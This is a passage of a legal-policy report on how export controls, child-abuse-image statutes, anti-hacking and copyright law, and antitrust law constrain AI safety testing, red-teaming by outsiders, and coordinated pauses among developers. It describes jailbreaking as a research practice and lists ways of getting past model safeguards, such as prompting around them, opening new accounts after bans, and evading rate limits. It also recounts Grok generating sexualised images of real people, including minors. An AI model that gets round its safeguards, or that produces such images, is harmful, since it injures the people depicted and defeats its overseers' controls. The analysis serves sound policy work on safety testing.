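The main exception that might cover the British and Canadian testers is License Exception GOV. As Bloomfield and colleagues describe it, GOV permits exports to a foreign government body or international organisation that works with the United States or an ally on biodefence or on stopping the spread of weapons. The recipient must use the technology for official, non-commercial purposes. A scientist at the British government's AI Security Institute might therefore qualify to read the answer about ricin, but a British consultant paid by the developer would not. Even the scientist's eligibility is uncertain if the developer wants the opinion mainly to sell its product.

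India joined the Australia Group in 2018, so an Indian tester should have the same EAR route as a British one, although a company should check the current country list before relying on this. An Indian citizen who has become a permanent resident of Britain counts as British. The tester's employer can matter more than nationality. The Bureau of Industry and Security gives the example of an Indian on leave from an organisation on its Entity List of restricted foreign parties. A company needs a licence to share any technology subject to the EAR with that person, because the release also counts as a transfer to the employer.

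The Chinese tester needs a licence under the EAR. BIS decides each application case by case under Part 742, and must refuse if the export would make a material contribution to chemical or biological weapons. It considers the stated use, the reliability of the parties and the risk that someone will divert the technology, and it applies an additional review policy to China. A developer can argue that reading a transcript under supervision in California contributes nothing to a weapon. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (mid-2026) explains that each application covers one person and includes a résumé, and that the company must keep the employee away from the controlled work while the application is pending.

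The ITAR make this route much less useful. A tester often cannot know whether the model's next answer will contain EAR technology or ITAR data, and the State Department has a policy of refusing ITAR licences for Chinese nationals. Just Security therefore concludes that developers may have to exclude Chinese nationals from tests designed to elicit weapons-related answers, but not from the models in general.

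The same uncertainty affects the other three. A British tester doesn't need a licence to read an answer about producing Nipah virus, but if the next answer explains how to modify the virus to kill more people, the developer may need the State Department's permission. Testing without a licence is safe only if the developer can keep the test from eliciting such answers or have an American read them first.

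### How far licences delay testing

Bloomfield and colleagues' main argument is that getting permission can take a month or more, while competition pushes developers to finish a test in weeks. They see three choices for a developer: delay the release and apply for licences, use only American citizens and accept a poorer test, or go ahead and risk civil and criminal penalties.

*Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the proceedings of a workshop on AI and international security, reports that many labs avoid the ITAR problem in another way, by testing only with information that is not controlled. This may be worse for safety than a delay, because a company can truthfully say it tested the model even though it left out the most dangerous subjects. The proceedings are the most direct evidence that export law changes how developers test, but they give no count and name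 no lab, and practice may have changed since 2023.

The timing argument is weaker when a developer uses the same testers repeatedly. Both agencies can issue authorisations that last several years and cover repeated transfers to named foreign parties. A developer that tests several models a year with the same six specialists could wait for permission once and then use it for each new model. If it has not applied for such an authorisation, its own planning causes part of the delay.

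These long authorisations suit a fixed set of questions better than an open-ended search for dangerous abilities. An applicant has to specify what it wants to share, but an AI safety test is supposed to reveal abilities that nobody expected. A licence to share information about ricin, for example, would not cover a surprising answer about a modified virus. The developer might also discover during the test that it needs an expert whom the licence does not name.

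There is little public evidence of delays. Bloomfield and colleagues cite OpenAI's request for general authorisations as evidence of a real problem, but they also name no test that a licence delayed. Much of the legal analysis comes from people at the Law Reform Institute, so agreement among several articles is not independent confirmation. Their reading of the regulations is still persuasive, particularly on the ITAR, because anyone can check it against the text.

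### The ban on helping weapons programmes

An all-American team avoids the deemed-export rule but faces another restriction. *§ 744.6 Restrictions on specific activities of “U.S. persons”*, in the government's online code of regulations (eCFR), prohibits American citizens and other "U.S. persons" from supporting the design, development or production of chemical or biological weapons anywhere in the world without a BIS licence. "Support" includes performing any contract, service or employment that a person knows "may assist or benefit" such work.

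An American employee might persuade a model to list the steps for making a pathogen more dangerous. The natural reading of the rule is that this is not support, because nobody is developing a weapon and the employee wants to prevent one. A nervous lawyer could reply that the answer is itself part of a weapon's design, that the employee deliberately produced it for work, and that the rule contains no explicit exception for good motives. Bloomfield and colleagues think the first reading is correct, but they worry that without explicit guidance from BIS, the risk of prison could deter researchers.

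A 2019 version of the rule, reproduced in LegalFix's *Section 744.6*, applied to work that a person "knows will directly assist" in making or using such weapons. The Bureau of Industry and Security revised the restrictions in January 2021, and the current rule requires only knowledge that the work "may assist or benefit" a weapons activity. This gives the nervous lawyer some support, because an indirect or merely possible benefit is easier to allege under the new wording. But there must still be a weapons activity to benefit, and a transcript that stays in a secure room does not obviously create one.

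The regulation allows no licence exceptions for support to biological weapons. It expressly excludes published information only from its provisions on advanced computer chips, so a tester cannot assume that using public sources exempts the test. BIS must deny a licence if the support would make a material contribution to a weapon. A developer that applied for a licence would therefore have to say that its test might support weapons development and then persuade BIS that any contribution would not be material.

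The problem is uncertainty about what the rule covers, so an explanation from BIS would suit it better than a licence. As of August 2026, the regulation excluded clerical work on chip exports and some government operations, but not AI safety tests.

### Technology control plans

Companies in other industries have employed foreign engineers under the deemed-export rule for decades. They use a technology control plan, a written procedure that determines who may see controlled technology and under what conditions. When BIS requires such a plan for a licence application, it looks for six elements: management commitment, physical security, information security, personnel screening, training and self-evaluation.

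The usual approach to information security is to lock up sensitive documents and record who opens them, as an aircraft manufacturer can do with its drawings. An AI developer has to change this approach because a model can write controlled information in response to a question. Just Security therefore recommends logging both what employees type into internal models and what the models answer. The company can use these logs to detect misuse and to report a violation to the government.

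Test logs also need protection, because a foreign security engineer who reads a logged answer containing a controlled method for producing ricin receives the same technology as the tester. A sensible plan would store flagged transcripts separately and limit access to people who may lawfully read them. It would also include steps for a tester to follow after an unexpected answer, such as stopping, locking the transcript and calling a designated reviewer before discussing it with colleagues.

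Vetting can also depend on how much access an employee has. In Just Security's proposal, the company would check most employees only for immigration status and against government lists of restricted people. It would also review the foreign contacts of employees who query unreleased models or run tests related to weapons and cyberattacks. The strictest checks would apply to the few who could disable a model's safeguards or copy its weights, the numbers that make it work. For them, the company could adapt the government's security clearance criteria, including foreign influence and financial vulnerability.

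An existing ITAR provision could serve as a model for reviewing foreign contacts. Under it, reviewers check for regular travel to certain countries, continuing contact with their agents or nationals, business ties and other signs that a person might pass on controlled information. This is better than judging people by passport alone, but keeping in touch with family can still count against them. Reviewers would have to distinguish a phone call to a parent from a relationship that a foreign government could exploit.

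Even with a good plan, a company needs a licence before it shows controlled technology to a Chinese specialist, however carefully it has vetted that person. But the plan keeps most of the staff away from the dangerous transcripts, so fewer people need a licence, and BIS can attach the plan's terms as conditions when it approves one.

### Hiring rules and background checks

The EAR do not require developers to hire only citizens. In the *Deemed Export FAQs*, the Bureau of Industry and Security states that the regulations do not prohibit or regulate the hiring of foreign nationals, and that a company may employ anyone with the right documents to work in the United States. The company needs a licence only if it intends to release controlled technology to a foreign national whose country cannot receive that technology without one.

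As in the invented release, a citizens-only policy may also break the law against citizenship discrimination. The EAR take part of their list of exempt people, including refugees, from that law. It allows employers to distinguish by citizenship where another law requires it, but the deemed-export rule does not require anyone to prefer a citizen to a refugee.

The harder case is a job that consists almost entirely of reading weapons-related transcripts. A British citizen on a temporary work visa may need a licence for some of that work, and a Chinese citizen may be unable to do the ITAR part. The company still doesn't have to ask every applicant for a passport. It can first check who has the right to work, then separately ask people in controlled roles for only the information it needs to decide their access. BIS says it usually gets the personal details for a licence application from a résumé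 or a company background check.

Background checks raise a different conflict in California, where most leading American developers are headquartered. Under the state's Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act, an employer that uses an outside firm's investigative report on a person must disclose the nature and scope of the inquiry in writing, get the person's written authorisation and let them request a copy of the report. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that these duties can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence, because a company should not share a counterintelligence assessment with the candidate.

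In early June 2026, the president issued a national security memorandum, NSPM-11, directing the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies to form partnerships with willing AI companies. The memorandum listed help with personnel vetting as one option. Just Security suggests the government could keep the sensitive information and send the company only a recommendation on access. Alternatively, Congress could override the relevant California procedures for a small set of sensitive jobs.

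People who argue for either solution on security grounds tend to overlook that it can prevent employees from correcting mistakes. An employee who loses access because of a secret recommendation can't point out that it confuses two people with the same name, as they could with a copy of a background report. If the government provides such recommendations, it should also let the employee appeal to an independent person, even if that person can't show the employee the file. For many roles, a company can avoid the conflict by checking status and public lists itself instead of ordering an investigative report.

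### Liability for a public model's answers

Export law can also encourage testing. Bloomfield and colleagues point out that if a public model gives controlled biological information to a foreign user, its developer may be involved in a deemed export. A company that takes this risk seriously has a reason to test the model for such information before the public can use it.

Just Security argues that the foreign user cannot be the exporter, because the user receives the information. The more plausible exporter is the company that built the model and gave the user access, at least if it runs the model on its own systems. Civil liability for export violations is strict, meaning it does not depend on fault, so the company could be liable even if the user tricked the model into answering.

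An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog is more cautious about the underlying theory. It attributes to the law professor Alan Rozenshtein the possibility that individual AI outputs "might" be technology if they contain information necessary to develop a controlled item. A Just Security article says outputs can clearly be subject to control. The definition of technology supports Just Security's view because it makes no exception for machine-generated information, but the agencies had not issued authoritative guidance when the article appeared.

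Developers cannot easily apply this theory to tests but not to products. If a model's answer about ricin is controlled technology when a British tester reads it in San Francisco, it is also controlled when a British customer reads it in London. If neither answer is technology, the law obstructs only the sharing of notes and questions that human experts wrote. A company that keeps foreign specialists out of a test for legal reasons but sells the unchanged model abroad has probably misunderstood the legal risk of either the test or the sales.

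Companies have some incentive to test, because a company that never tests may still be liable for what its model reveals. But if a company finds a dangerous answer and releases the model anyway, the test record could help prosecutors show that it broke the law knowingly. Some lawyers might therefore advise companies to test less. Regulators could counter this by treating companies more leniently in enforcement if they test thoroughly and fix what they find.

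### The proposed exemptions

Bloomfield and colleagues ask BIS and the State Department to issue guidance that explains which licences suit biosecurity tests, commits the agencies to faster review with a guaranteed response time, and confirms that honest testing does not require a licence under the ban on supporting weapons work. They also ask for a new EAR licence exception and a matching ITAR exemption, so that approved organisations could test with foreign specialists without applying case by case.

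The proposed exemptions would cover only nationals of specified low-risk countries. Organisations would have to follow security procedures, screen staff, keep test records for the government, and undergo periodic audits. These conditions would reduce the risk that a spy joins a safety team to read its most dangerous transcripts, but they cannot eliminate it, since a screened employee from an allied country may still leak.

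The ITAR exemption would make the larger difference. Nationals of low-risk countries can already read most of the EAR technology without a licence, so a new EAR exception would help them mainly with ricin and saxitoxin. The ITAR gives them no comparable access for biological agents. An ITAR exemption would open the most sensitive part of a test to British and Canadian experts, so the State Department would have the most reason to hesitate. Neither would help the Chinese specialist if the agencies limited it to low-risk countries.

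Guidance on the ban on supporting weapons work seems the easiest request to grant, because it would release no technology and would only confirm what the rule arguably already means. BIS could define a genuine test by its controls, such as a written test plan, restricted transcripts and a ban on physically making the weapons agent, so that a weapons developer could not qualify just by calling the work an evaluation.

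There is little sign that either agency has acted on these requests. After the dispute over foreign access to Anthropic's models ended on 30 June 2026, Just Security was still urging the government to publish a framework for vetting foreign staff, so that companies would not have to infer the rules from orders given to one firm. The August 2026 text of Part 734 excludes published information and fundamental research from the EAR but does not mention safety tests.

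Relief for biology alone would also leave out part of the testing, because developers usually test for chemical, radiological and nuclear dangers at the same time. Bloomfield and colleagues want the agencies to cover all of them. But the countries that need no licence vary with the danger being tested. For many nuclear items on the BIS list, the relevant group is the Nuclear Suppliers Group, not the Australia Group. The Energy Department separately controls technology for producing the special nuclear materials used in weapons, and neither BIS nor the State Department can waive its rules. A single exemption for all these tests would therefore need the agreement of three departments.

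## Testing for illegal output, and the law on outside testers

No American agency runs a procedure for permitting a developer to test whether its image model will produce CSAM, whereas a developer that needs a foreign expert for a weapons test can at least apply for a licence. *Position* (Kale, Portnoff and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Carnegie Mellon University and the child-protection non-profit Thorn, sets out what the law allows each party to do. Developers may check files against hashes of known abuse images, but with narrow exceptions they may not hold the images or train a model on them. Reporting hotlines may hold the images, but only law enforcement may generate new ones, and police agencies might lack the money or skill to test a model.

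### The two federal offences

Section 2252A of the federal criminal code makes it a crime to knowingly receive, distribute or possess what the code calls child pornography. The term covers photographs of real abuse, pictures altered to show an identifiable child, and computer-generated images that a viewer could not tell from photographs. A first offence of receiving or distributing carries five to 20 years in prison. Possession carries up to ten years, or up to 20 if the image shows a child under 12. Attempts carry the same penalties, so on a literal reading a tester may commit a crime by asking a model for such an image, even if the model refuses.

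For an image of a child who does not exist, most of section 2252A gives the accused an affirmative defence. They can escape conviction by proving that nobody used an actual minor to produce the image. The defence is unavailable if the image shows an identifiable child, and a tester cannot know in advance whether a generated face will match a real one. Congress wrote this part of the law in 2003, long before today's image generators existed, and the statute does not settle whether training a model on photographs of real children counts as "using" them.

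Section 1466A of the U.S. Code, headed *Obscene visual representations of the sexual abuse of children*, removes most of the reassurance testers have left. It applies to any kind of visual depiction, including drawings, and prosecutors need not show that the child exists. Producing an obscene depiction carries the same sentence of five to 20 years. One branch of the offence exempts images with serious scientific value, but the image itself must have that value, and a careful lawyer would not promise that a court would find any in a model's test output.

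The Constitution protects some of this material. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford interviewed in *The Policy Implications of Grok's 'Mass Digital Undressing Spree'* (Hendrix, 2026), explains that the Supreme Court extended free-speech protection to wholly virtual images unless they are obscene. Appeal courts have mostly refused that protection for altered images of identifiable children. Pfefferkorn has also seen the Justice Department use the obscenity offence in at least half a dozen cases over wholly AI-generated images. So some test outputs would be lawful, but testers would not know which ones until they had made them.

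Neither section contains an exception for safety testing. Arkansas and some other states exempt adversarial testing from their own possession laws, according to *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Mithani, 2025), but a state exemption does not protect testers from federal charges.

### Fewer than three images

Both statutes offer a narrow defense to someone who ends up with an illegal image. The accused must have possessed fewer than three such images, and must promptly and in good faith have either destroyed them or reported them to a law enforcement agency and given it access. The accused must not have kept the images or let anyone else see them in the meantime.

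This defence suits a person who stumbles on an image and deletes it, but not a tester. It covers only possession, so a tester charged with producing or receiving the image could not use it. A tester relying on it also could not show the image to the engineer who has to fix the fault, or keep it to check the repair.

The numerical limit rules out systematic testing. Suppose a model produces an illegal image once in 10,000 requests, which would be a good record for most kinds of harmful output. A test of 100,000 requests would then yield about ten illegal images. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate was below one in 10,000, a developer would need about 30,000 requests without a failure. Each request might itself count as an attempted offence.

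### The duty to report

The U.S. Code's *Reporting requirements of providers* (2022) requires a provider of online services that gains actual knowledge of apparent child pornography to notify the CyberTipline as soon as reasonably possible. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a private non-profit, runs this tip line and passes reports to the police. The U.S. Congress' *Revising Existing Procedures On Reporting via Technology Act* (2024) raised the maximum fine for a first wilful failure to report from $150,000 to $850,000 for the largest providers, and to $600,000 for others. It also requires providers to preserve the reported material for a year, up from 90 days.

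The law shields providers from most claims and charges arising from reporting and preserving an image, but it does not shield the act of generating it. A company that reports the output of its own test therefore sends the authorities a record that its employee made the image, and must then keep the image securely for a year. The statute expressly does not require providers to search for such material, so a company that never tests has nothing to report.

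The Tech Coalition's *How red teaming can help reduce child safety risks in generative AI* (2026) describes a partial remedy, a standard template the industry body has written for reporting AI-generated material, including material from red-teaming, to the CyberTipline. The template makes clear that the image came from a test and that there is no typical suspect or victim, which helps NCMEC and the police decide what needs urgent attention. Using the template probably also makes prosecution less likely, though it gives no immunity.

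The coalition also worries that the public will judge companies by the raw number of harmful outputs, which would make those that test least look best. Five hundred harmful outputs from 1,000 attempts would be alarming, but 500 from ten million might come from a strong model and a thorough test.

### The Stanford interviews

In 2025 Pfefferkorn, Shelby Grossman and colleagues published the most direct evidence that these laws affect testing. According to Stanford's *New Report on AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, they interviewed 52 people, analysed documents from four public school districts and coded state legislation. One of their main findings was that legal risk was hindering red-teaming for CSAM at mainstream companies that build AI models. Pfefferkorn told Hendrix that employees feared going to prison for doing their jobs, and that the companies feared bad publicity as well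 as prosecution.

The study covered much more than testing. Its interviewees included teachers, police officers, legislators and victims, and only some of the platform staff worked for AI companies, as Pfefferkorn notes in Techdirt's *Another Look At The STOP CSAM Act* (2025). So the finding rests on a modest number of people, some of whose employers would benefit from immunity. It cannot show how many tests companies abandoned or what those tests would have found.

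Still, the finding is credible, because the statutes plainly create the risk and people who don't sell models describe the same effect. David Rust-Smith, an engineer at Thorn, told Mithani that the organisation would do more red-teaming if it could, but was too unsure which parts of the work were legally risky. Thorn relies on partners that are legally allowed to store and review the material, so when a detection tool performs badly, its engineers have to wait for the partners' feedback.

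Some companies test for illegal output despite the legal risk. Anthropic told Mithani that its in-house experts red-team for child sexual exploitation material, but did not explain how. Kale and colleagues examined the public documents for 14 widely used image and video generators and found that only those for OpenAI's two Sora models reported an evaluation aimed at CSAM. Five of the generators, including Midjourney and Grok Imagine, had no public model card. As the researchers stress, a company may have safeguards that it does not describe, but a parent or a regulator cannot tell whether those safeguards exist.

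### Lawful substitutes

The usual substitute is to test separately whether a model can produce adult sexual content and ordinary depictions of children. Thorn reasons that a model able to produce both can probably combine them. Kale and colleagues report that developers either run such substitute tests or avoid the subject altogether.

Testing the two abilities separately can justify removing one of them. For example, a company that sells illustrations for schoolbooks may decide that its model does not need to depict nudity. But a general-purpose model will often have both abilities, so the developer learns little by confirming this. The developer cannot learn from these tests how often the model combines the abilities, whether filters would catch the combined output, or whether a recent repair worked.

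Developers also cannot assume that cleaning the training data solves the problem. Cretu, Kireev, Abdalla and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses*, studied the removal of images of children from that data and found that current filtering gives limited protection to models that a company keeps on its own servers and none to models whose weights anyone can download. Filtering also made the models worse at depicting children in innocent scenes. Elissa Redmiles, a member of the team, told Mithani that in an early result the researchers could still get a picture of a child wearing glasses after filtering out about 94 per cent of the images of children. They used glasses as a stand-in for content that they could not lawfully test. The experiment is good evidence that models can still produce what filtering is meant to prevent, but it does not show exactly how a model would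 behave with the illegal combination.

Kale and colleagues suggest research into audits that stop before an image is finished. Such audits could spare testers from seeing disturbing pictures, but the legal benefit is less certain. Section 1466A's definition of a visual depiction includes stored data that a computer can convert into an image, so a prosecutor might argue that the unfinished output is already a visual depiction.

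Partnering with a hotline helps developers much more with detection tools, which need existing images, than with generators. The hotline can give a developer secure, limited access to material it lawfully holds, but the hotline is not allowed to prompt a model to make more. The Tech Coalition accepts that the law limits what testing can reveal, but says lawful tests still expose weak safeguards. Both points seem right. A test with lawful content can show that a filter fails on obvious requests, so a developer that has not run even these tests cannot give the criminal law as its reason.

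### The Grok images

A scandal renewed the argument in late December 2025 and early January 2026, when users of the social network X asked Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress people in photographs. Reuters counted 102 attempts to put people into bikinis in one ten-minute period. Some of the images sexualised children. Prompted by a user, the Grok account posted an apology for an image, generated on 28 December, of two girls who looked between 12 and 16. French ministers reported content to prosecutors, and Indian officials threatened legal action.

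Pfefferkorn used the occasion to argue again in the New York Times that the law should let well-intentioned companies test their models properly. *Adequate Red Teaming of A.I. Models Requires Better Policy*, a Pixel Envy blog post about the article, agrees about the law but doubts that xAI was much interested in a safer model.

The doubt is reasonable, and Grok is weak evidence for the legal argument. xAI could have hired adults, photographed them with their consent and checked whether Grok would undress them on request. No law on child abuse images prevented that test. The company also had warnings from its own staff. Pfefferkorn recalls that Business Insider had spoken months earlier to about a dozen xAI workers, who had seen many users ask for CSAM. The scandal does show the harm that results when safeguards fail on a widely used service, and a careful company would want to test for that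 harm as directly as the law allows.

### The case against broad immunity

To stop offenders from claiming an exemption meant for testers, Pfefferkorn would protect only a particular company's employees and contractors. This would exclude most impostors, but not offenders whom the company hires.

A second danger is that a large test could leave a company with a collection of images that a thief or an employee might copy. Congress addressed a similar danger in 2024, when it gave NCMEC's contractors limited immunity. It required them to minimise the number of employees with access, encrypt the material, undergo an independent security audit every year and promptly fix any problems the auditors find. A testing exemption could impose the same conditions, or require the company to destroy each image once it has recorded the result. Under either approach, some people would still have to look at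 the images, and Kale and colleagues cite trauma and post-traumatic stress among the risks for staff exposed to this material.

The images can also harm children who have no connection to the company. Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff (2025) argue in *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* that synthetic material can have direct victims. Offenders have used AI to make sexual images of children who had not previously been abused, to victimise known survivors again, and to assist grooming and extortion. A tester does not intend any of this, but if a model reproduces a real survivor's face, the tester has made another abuse image of that person. The survivor may object to the image's existence even if it never leaves the laboratory.

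For the same reason, a promise from prosecutors would not remove all of a company's legal risk. Section 2252A lets anyone aggrieved by the conduct sue for compensation and punitive damages. Lehane asked the Justice Department for immunity, but the department cannot waive a survivor's claim.

The likely benefit is also limited. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British hotline, assessed 8,029 AI-generated images and videos in 2025 as showing realistic child sexual abuse, according to its *AI CSAM Report 2026* (2026). Most such material comes from open-source models, which offenders can retrain on their own computers, according to Kale and colleagues. Better tests of a commercial chatbot would not affect a model that an offender has already downloaded, although they might lead a developer not to release the next one.

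These objections are a better argument for a narrow exemption than for no exemption. A company that cannot test its model directly will often release it anyway, and offenders then make the images without any of the controls that a laboratory could impose. The British testing defence and the American immunity proposals are attempts to define a narrow exemption.

*Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers* (Mojica-Hanke, Goger and colleagues, 2026) concludes that under German law an independent developer, a researcher or a company's legal representative may be criminally liable for supporting a user's offence. Liability depends on intent and on circumstances such as how well the provider moderates content, so these people have a strong interest in knowing whether the moderation works.

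### Outside researchers and anti-hacking law

If Congress protected only employees and contractors, it would leave out independent researchers. They already face legal obstacles when they test for lawful but harmful output, such as discriminatory answers or advice on writing malware. A company can authorise its own staff to attack its model, but an outsider usually works through an ordinary account under the company's terms.

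These terms often prohibit the work. Klyman, Longpre and colleagues (2025), in *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, report that company policies did not allow researchers to jailbreak ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini (get around the model's safeguards), even to assess threats to national security. Researchers who did so could lose their accounts or be sued.

Two federal statutes make that threat more serious. Under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a company can allege that a tester's access was unauthorised because it went beyond what the account allowed. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act prohibits circumventing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, including software. Klyman and colleagues mention that OpenAI made a similar accusation when the New York Times sued it over copyright, alleging that the newspaper's research on ChatGPT amounted to hacking.

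The Justice Department eased the first problem for some researchers in 2022, when it adopted a policy of not prosecuting "good-faith security research" under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Before this, as Mithani explains, the risk of prosecution discouraged researchers from reporting flaws. But the policy restrains only prosecutors, so companies can still sue, and it covers only security research. If a chatbot gives worse medical advice to women, that is a serious flaw but not obviously a security flaw.

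In 2024, researchers sought an exemption from section 1201 for tests of AI trustworthiness. The Librarian of Congress can grant such exemptions every three years, on the Copyright Office's advice. The Justice Department and members of Congress wrote to the office in support of protecting this research.

The Librarian refused, largely because the researchers did not need an exemption for most of what they do. In an analysis for the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, Harley Geiger and Tanvi Chopra list three common practices that the Copyright Office does not regard as circumvention:

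- using prompts to get past a model's safeguards;
- opening a new account after a company has suspended the old one;
- getting around limits on how quickly a user may send requests.

Geiger and Chopra, who write from the side that asked for this clarification, call it good news. A reading that the law does not apply is in one respect better than an exemption, which expires and has conditions. But this is only the office's interpretation. It does not cover a researcher who breaks encryption for a purpose other than security, and it does not affect the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act or a company's terms of service. Someone who opens a second account after a ban may be safe under copyright law but still in breach of contract. The next round of exemptions is due in 2027.

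### What companies promise outsiders

A company can remove much of the remaining risk itself, because it is usually the one that would sue. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre, Kapoor, Klyman and colleagues proposed that developers make two promises to people who test publicly released systems. The first, a legal safe harbour, is a promise not to sue over good-faith research that follows established practice for disclosing flaws. The second, a technical safe harbour, is a promise not to suspend or slow down the accounts of vetted researchers. Independent reviewers would help decide who qualified, so that a company could not admit only researchers it favoured. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter in support.

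The team compared the policies of seven developers and found that none gave outsiders comprehensive protection. Several had legal protections for security research, but Meta, for example, reserved the sole right to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith. Some companies then changed their policies. OpenAI extended its safe harbour to research on "model issues" and some academic safety work after seeing a draft of the paper. Anthropic began paying for reports of jailbreaks that work across high-risk subjects such as CBRN weapons. Cohere allowed deliberate stress tests but made no explicit legal promise.

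Companies have a fair reason to hesitate, since a ban on jailbreaking is a safety measure, and a request for working malware looks the same whether a researcher or a criminal types it. Klyman and colleagues would let courts and reviewers judge the researcher's conduct afterwards, and would protect only those who obey the law and disclose flaws responsibly. The requirement to obey the law keeps CSAM testing outside any company's safe harbour, because a developer can waive its own right to sue but cannot authorise a crime.

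In 2026 outsiders still depend mostly on what each company chooses to offer. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program resembles a technical safe harbour for one field, cybersecurity, but for most users Anthropic alone decides whom to admit. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that evaluators typically need an individual contract for deeper access to unreleased models or internal records. The public rarely sees the terms of these contracts, and the developer can strongly influence what the evaluators examine and publish.

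Brundage and colleagues want governments and developers to adopt targeted safe harbours for research and auditing, provided that auditors follow established good practice. They add that the protection must not leave a gap in liability. If a careless auditor let someone steal a model's weights, for example, blanket immunity would leave the people harmed with nobody to claim against.

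## Agreements between rival developers and exclusive access under competition law

An agreement between rival developers to take a safety measure can break competition law, also called antitrust law. This law generally requires companies to decide separately what to make, when to sell it and how much to charge. Rivals that take a safety measure together may end up making some of these decisions jointly.

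### Section 1 and its two tests

Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements that restrain trade. Read literally, it would prohibit nearly every contract, so courts apply it only to unreasonable restraints. A plaintiff must prove that separate companies made an agreement and that it unreasonably restrains competition. A company that decides on its own to delay a model therefore does not violate section 1.

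Courts judge most agreements under the rule of reason, which weighs an agreement's harms to competition against its benefits. Under *Ohio v. American Express* (2018), the plaintiff must first show that the agreement substantially harms competition, for example by raising prices or reducing quality. The defendants must then show that it also benefits competition. If they succeed, the plaintiff can still win by showing that a less harmful arrangement would have produced the same benefit.

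The plaintiff can skip this work when the per se rule applies. Under that rule, courts condemn price fixing, bid rigging, market division and output limits without asking whether they did any good. Holland & Knight considers the choice between the two tests decisive for an agreement to slow AI development. If a court classes the agreement as a "naked" restraint, whose sole purpose is to restrict production, a safety argument is unlikely to save it.

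Courts sometimes judge an agreement to limit output under the rule of reason instead of the per se rule. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), the Supreme Court considered a plan by the American college sports association to limit the number of televised football games. It applied the rule of reason because a league cannot exist without some common rules, but still struck the plan down. AI developers would find it harder to persuade a court to apply the rule of reason, since each can build a model without the others.

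Private plaintiffs who win an antitrust case can recover three times their damages. Nicholas Felstead, a fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, points out in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026) that state attorneys general can sue even if the federal agencies choose not to. Felstead thinks the prospect of years in court deters companies from collaborations that courts might eventually allow.

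### Four kinds of cooperation, from low risk to high

Sharing technical threat data carries the least antitrust risk. A list of malware signatures or suspicious internet addresses helps a rival defend itself but does not reveal what the sender plans to charge or release. According to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, the federal agencies' 2014 statement on cybersecurity reassured companies about sharing this kind of data, as distinct from information on prices, output, customers, costs and strategy.

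Sharing data between rival developers carries more antitrust risk when the data identify customers. A developer that names a suspicious account also tells its rivals who buys from it, and if they all agree to refuse that customer, a court may treat the agreement as a group boycott. Developers can avoid most of this risk by sharing coded identifiers and letting each company decide separately what to do about a match.

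Common test standards are usually lawful too. When several companies use the same tests, their results are easier to compare, and a court can count that as a benefit to competition. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) cites OpenAI and Anthropic's 2025 joint evaluation of publicly released models as an example of what rivals can already do.

It is riskier for developers to agree on the score a model must reach before anyone may sell it. As the newsletter article *The "Safety" Cartel* points out, a company that helps to set a threshold gains influence over when a competitor's model passes. Companies in other industries have abused safety standards this way. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court refused antitrust immunity to makers of steel pipes for electrical wiring. They had packed a fire-safety association's meeting with recruits, who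 voted to keep plastic pipes out of its model electrical code. Developers can reduce the risk by publishing the tests, opening the process to smaller companies and letting each participant decide how to respond to a bad score.

When developers give the government early access to their models, the antitrust risk depends on whether they make their promises to the government or to each other. If each company separately agrees with CAISI to submit a model for 30 days, the rivals have made no agreement among themselves. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* describes a harder case, in which several developers would like to give officials more time but each fears losing customers if it waits alone. A mutual promise to wait 90 days would solve this problem, but it could delay every participant's release by two months, and a court could treat it as a limit on output.

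Official approval would not necessarily protect developers. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies that had propped up petrol prices argued that federal officials knew of their scheme and tolerated it. The Supreme Court held that such knowledge and tolerance would not have given the companies immunity. The ruling is a caution for developers that rely on documents such as the voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight that six AI companies signed with President Trump in September 2026 (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

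An agreement to delay a model carries the most legal risk. Felstead examines a scheme proposed by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer stops work on it and notifies the others, who stop work on similar models. They resume once they meet defined safety thresholds.

The legal risk grows with the degree of commitment. If each company decides on its own to pause under public pressure, there is no agreement and little legal risk. If they all sign a contract to pause, a court may hold it illegal per se. As a compromise, each developer could contract separately with the same auditor, which would run the tests and trigger the pauses. Felstead thinks this is easier to defend, although one company's failed test would still halt another company's product. To make a pause hold, companies need commitments,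 notices, inspections and consequences for cheating, all of which would help a plaintiff prove that an agreement existed and what it required.

### Public safety as a defence

The leading case on safety arguments is *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics barred its members from discussing prices until a client had chosen an engineer. When the government sued, the society argued that price competition would encourage careless, cheap designs and endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this argument, calling it "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act".

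The Court reasoned that Congress had already decided that competition serves the public, so a defendant cannot ask a judge to decide otherwise for a particular industry. The rule of reason therefore considers only effects on competition, and the Court did not need to find that the engineers were insincere or that cheap bridges were safe. Developers who say that they delayed their models because racing is dangerous would be making almost the same argument as the engineers.

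The Supreme Court has kept to this position since. In 1990 it held that a boycott by lawyers seeking better pay for representing poor defendants was illegal despite its social purpose. In *NCAA v. Alston* (2021) it again declined to give special treatment to restraints that serve important goals other than competition, and said that requests for such treatment should go to Congress.

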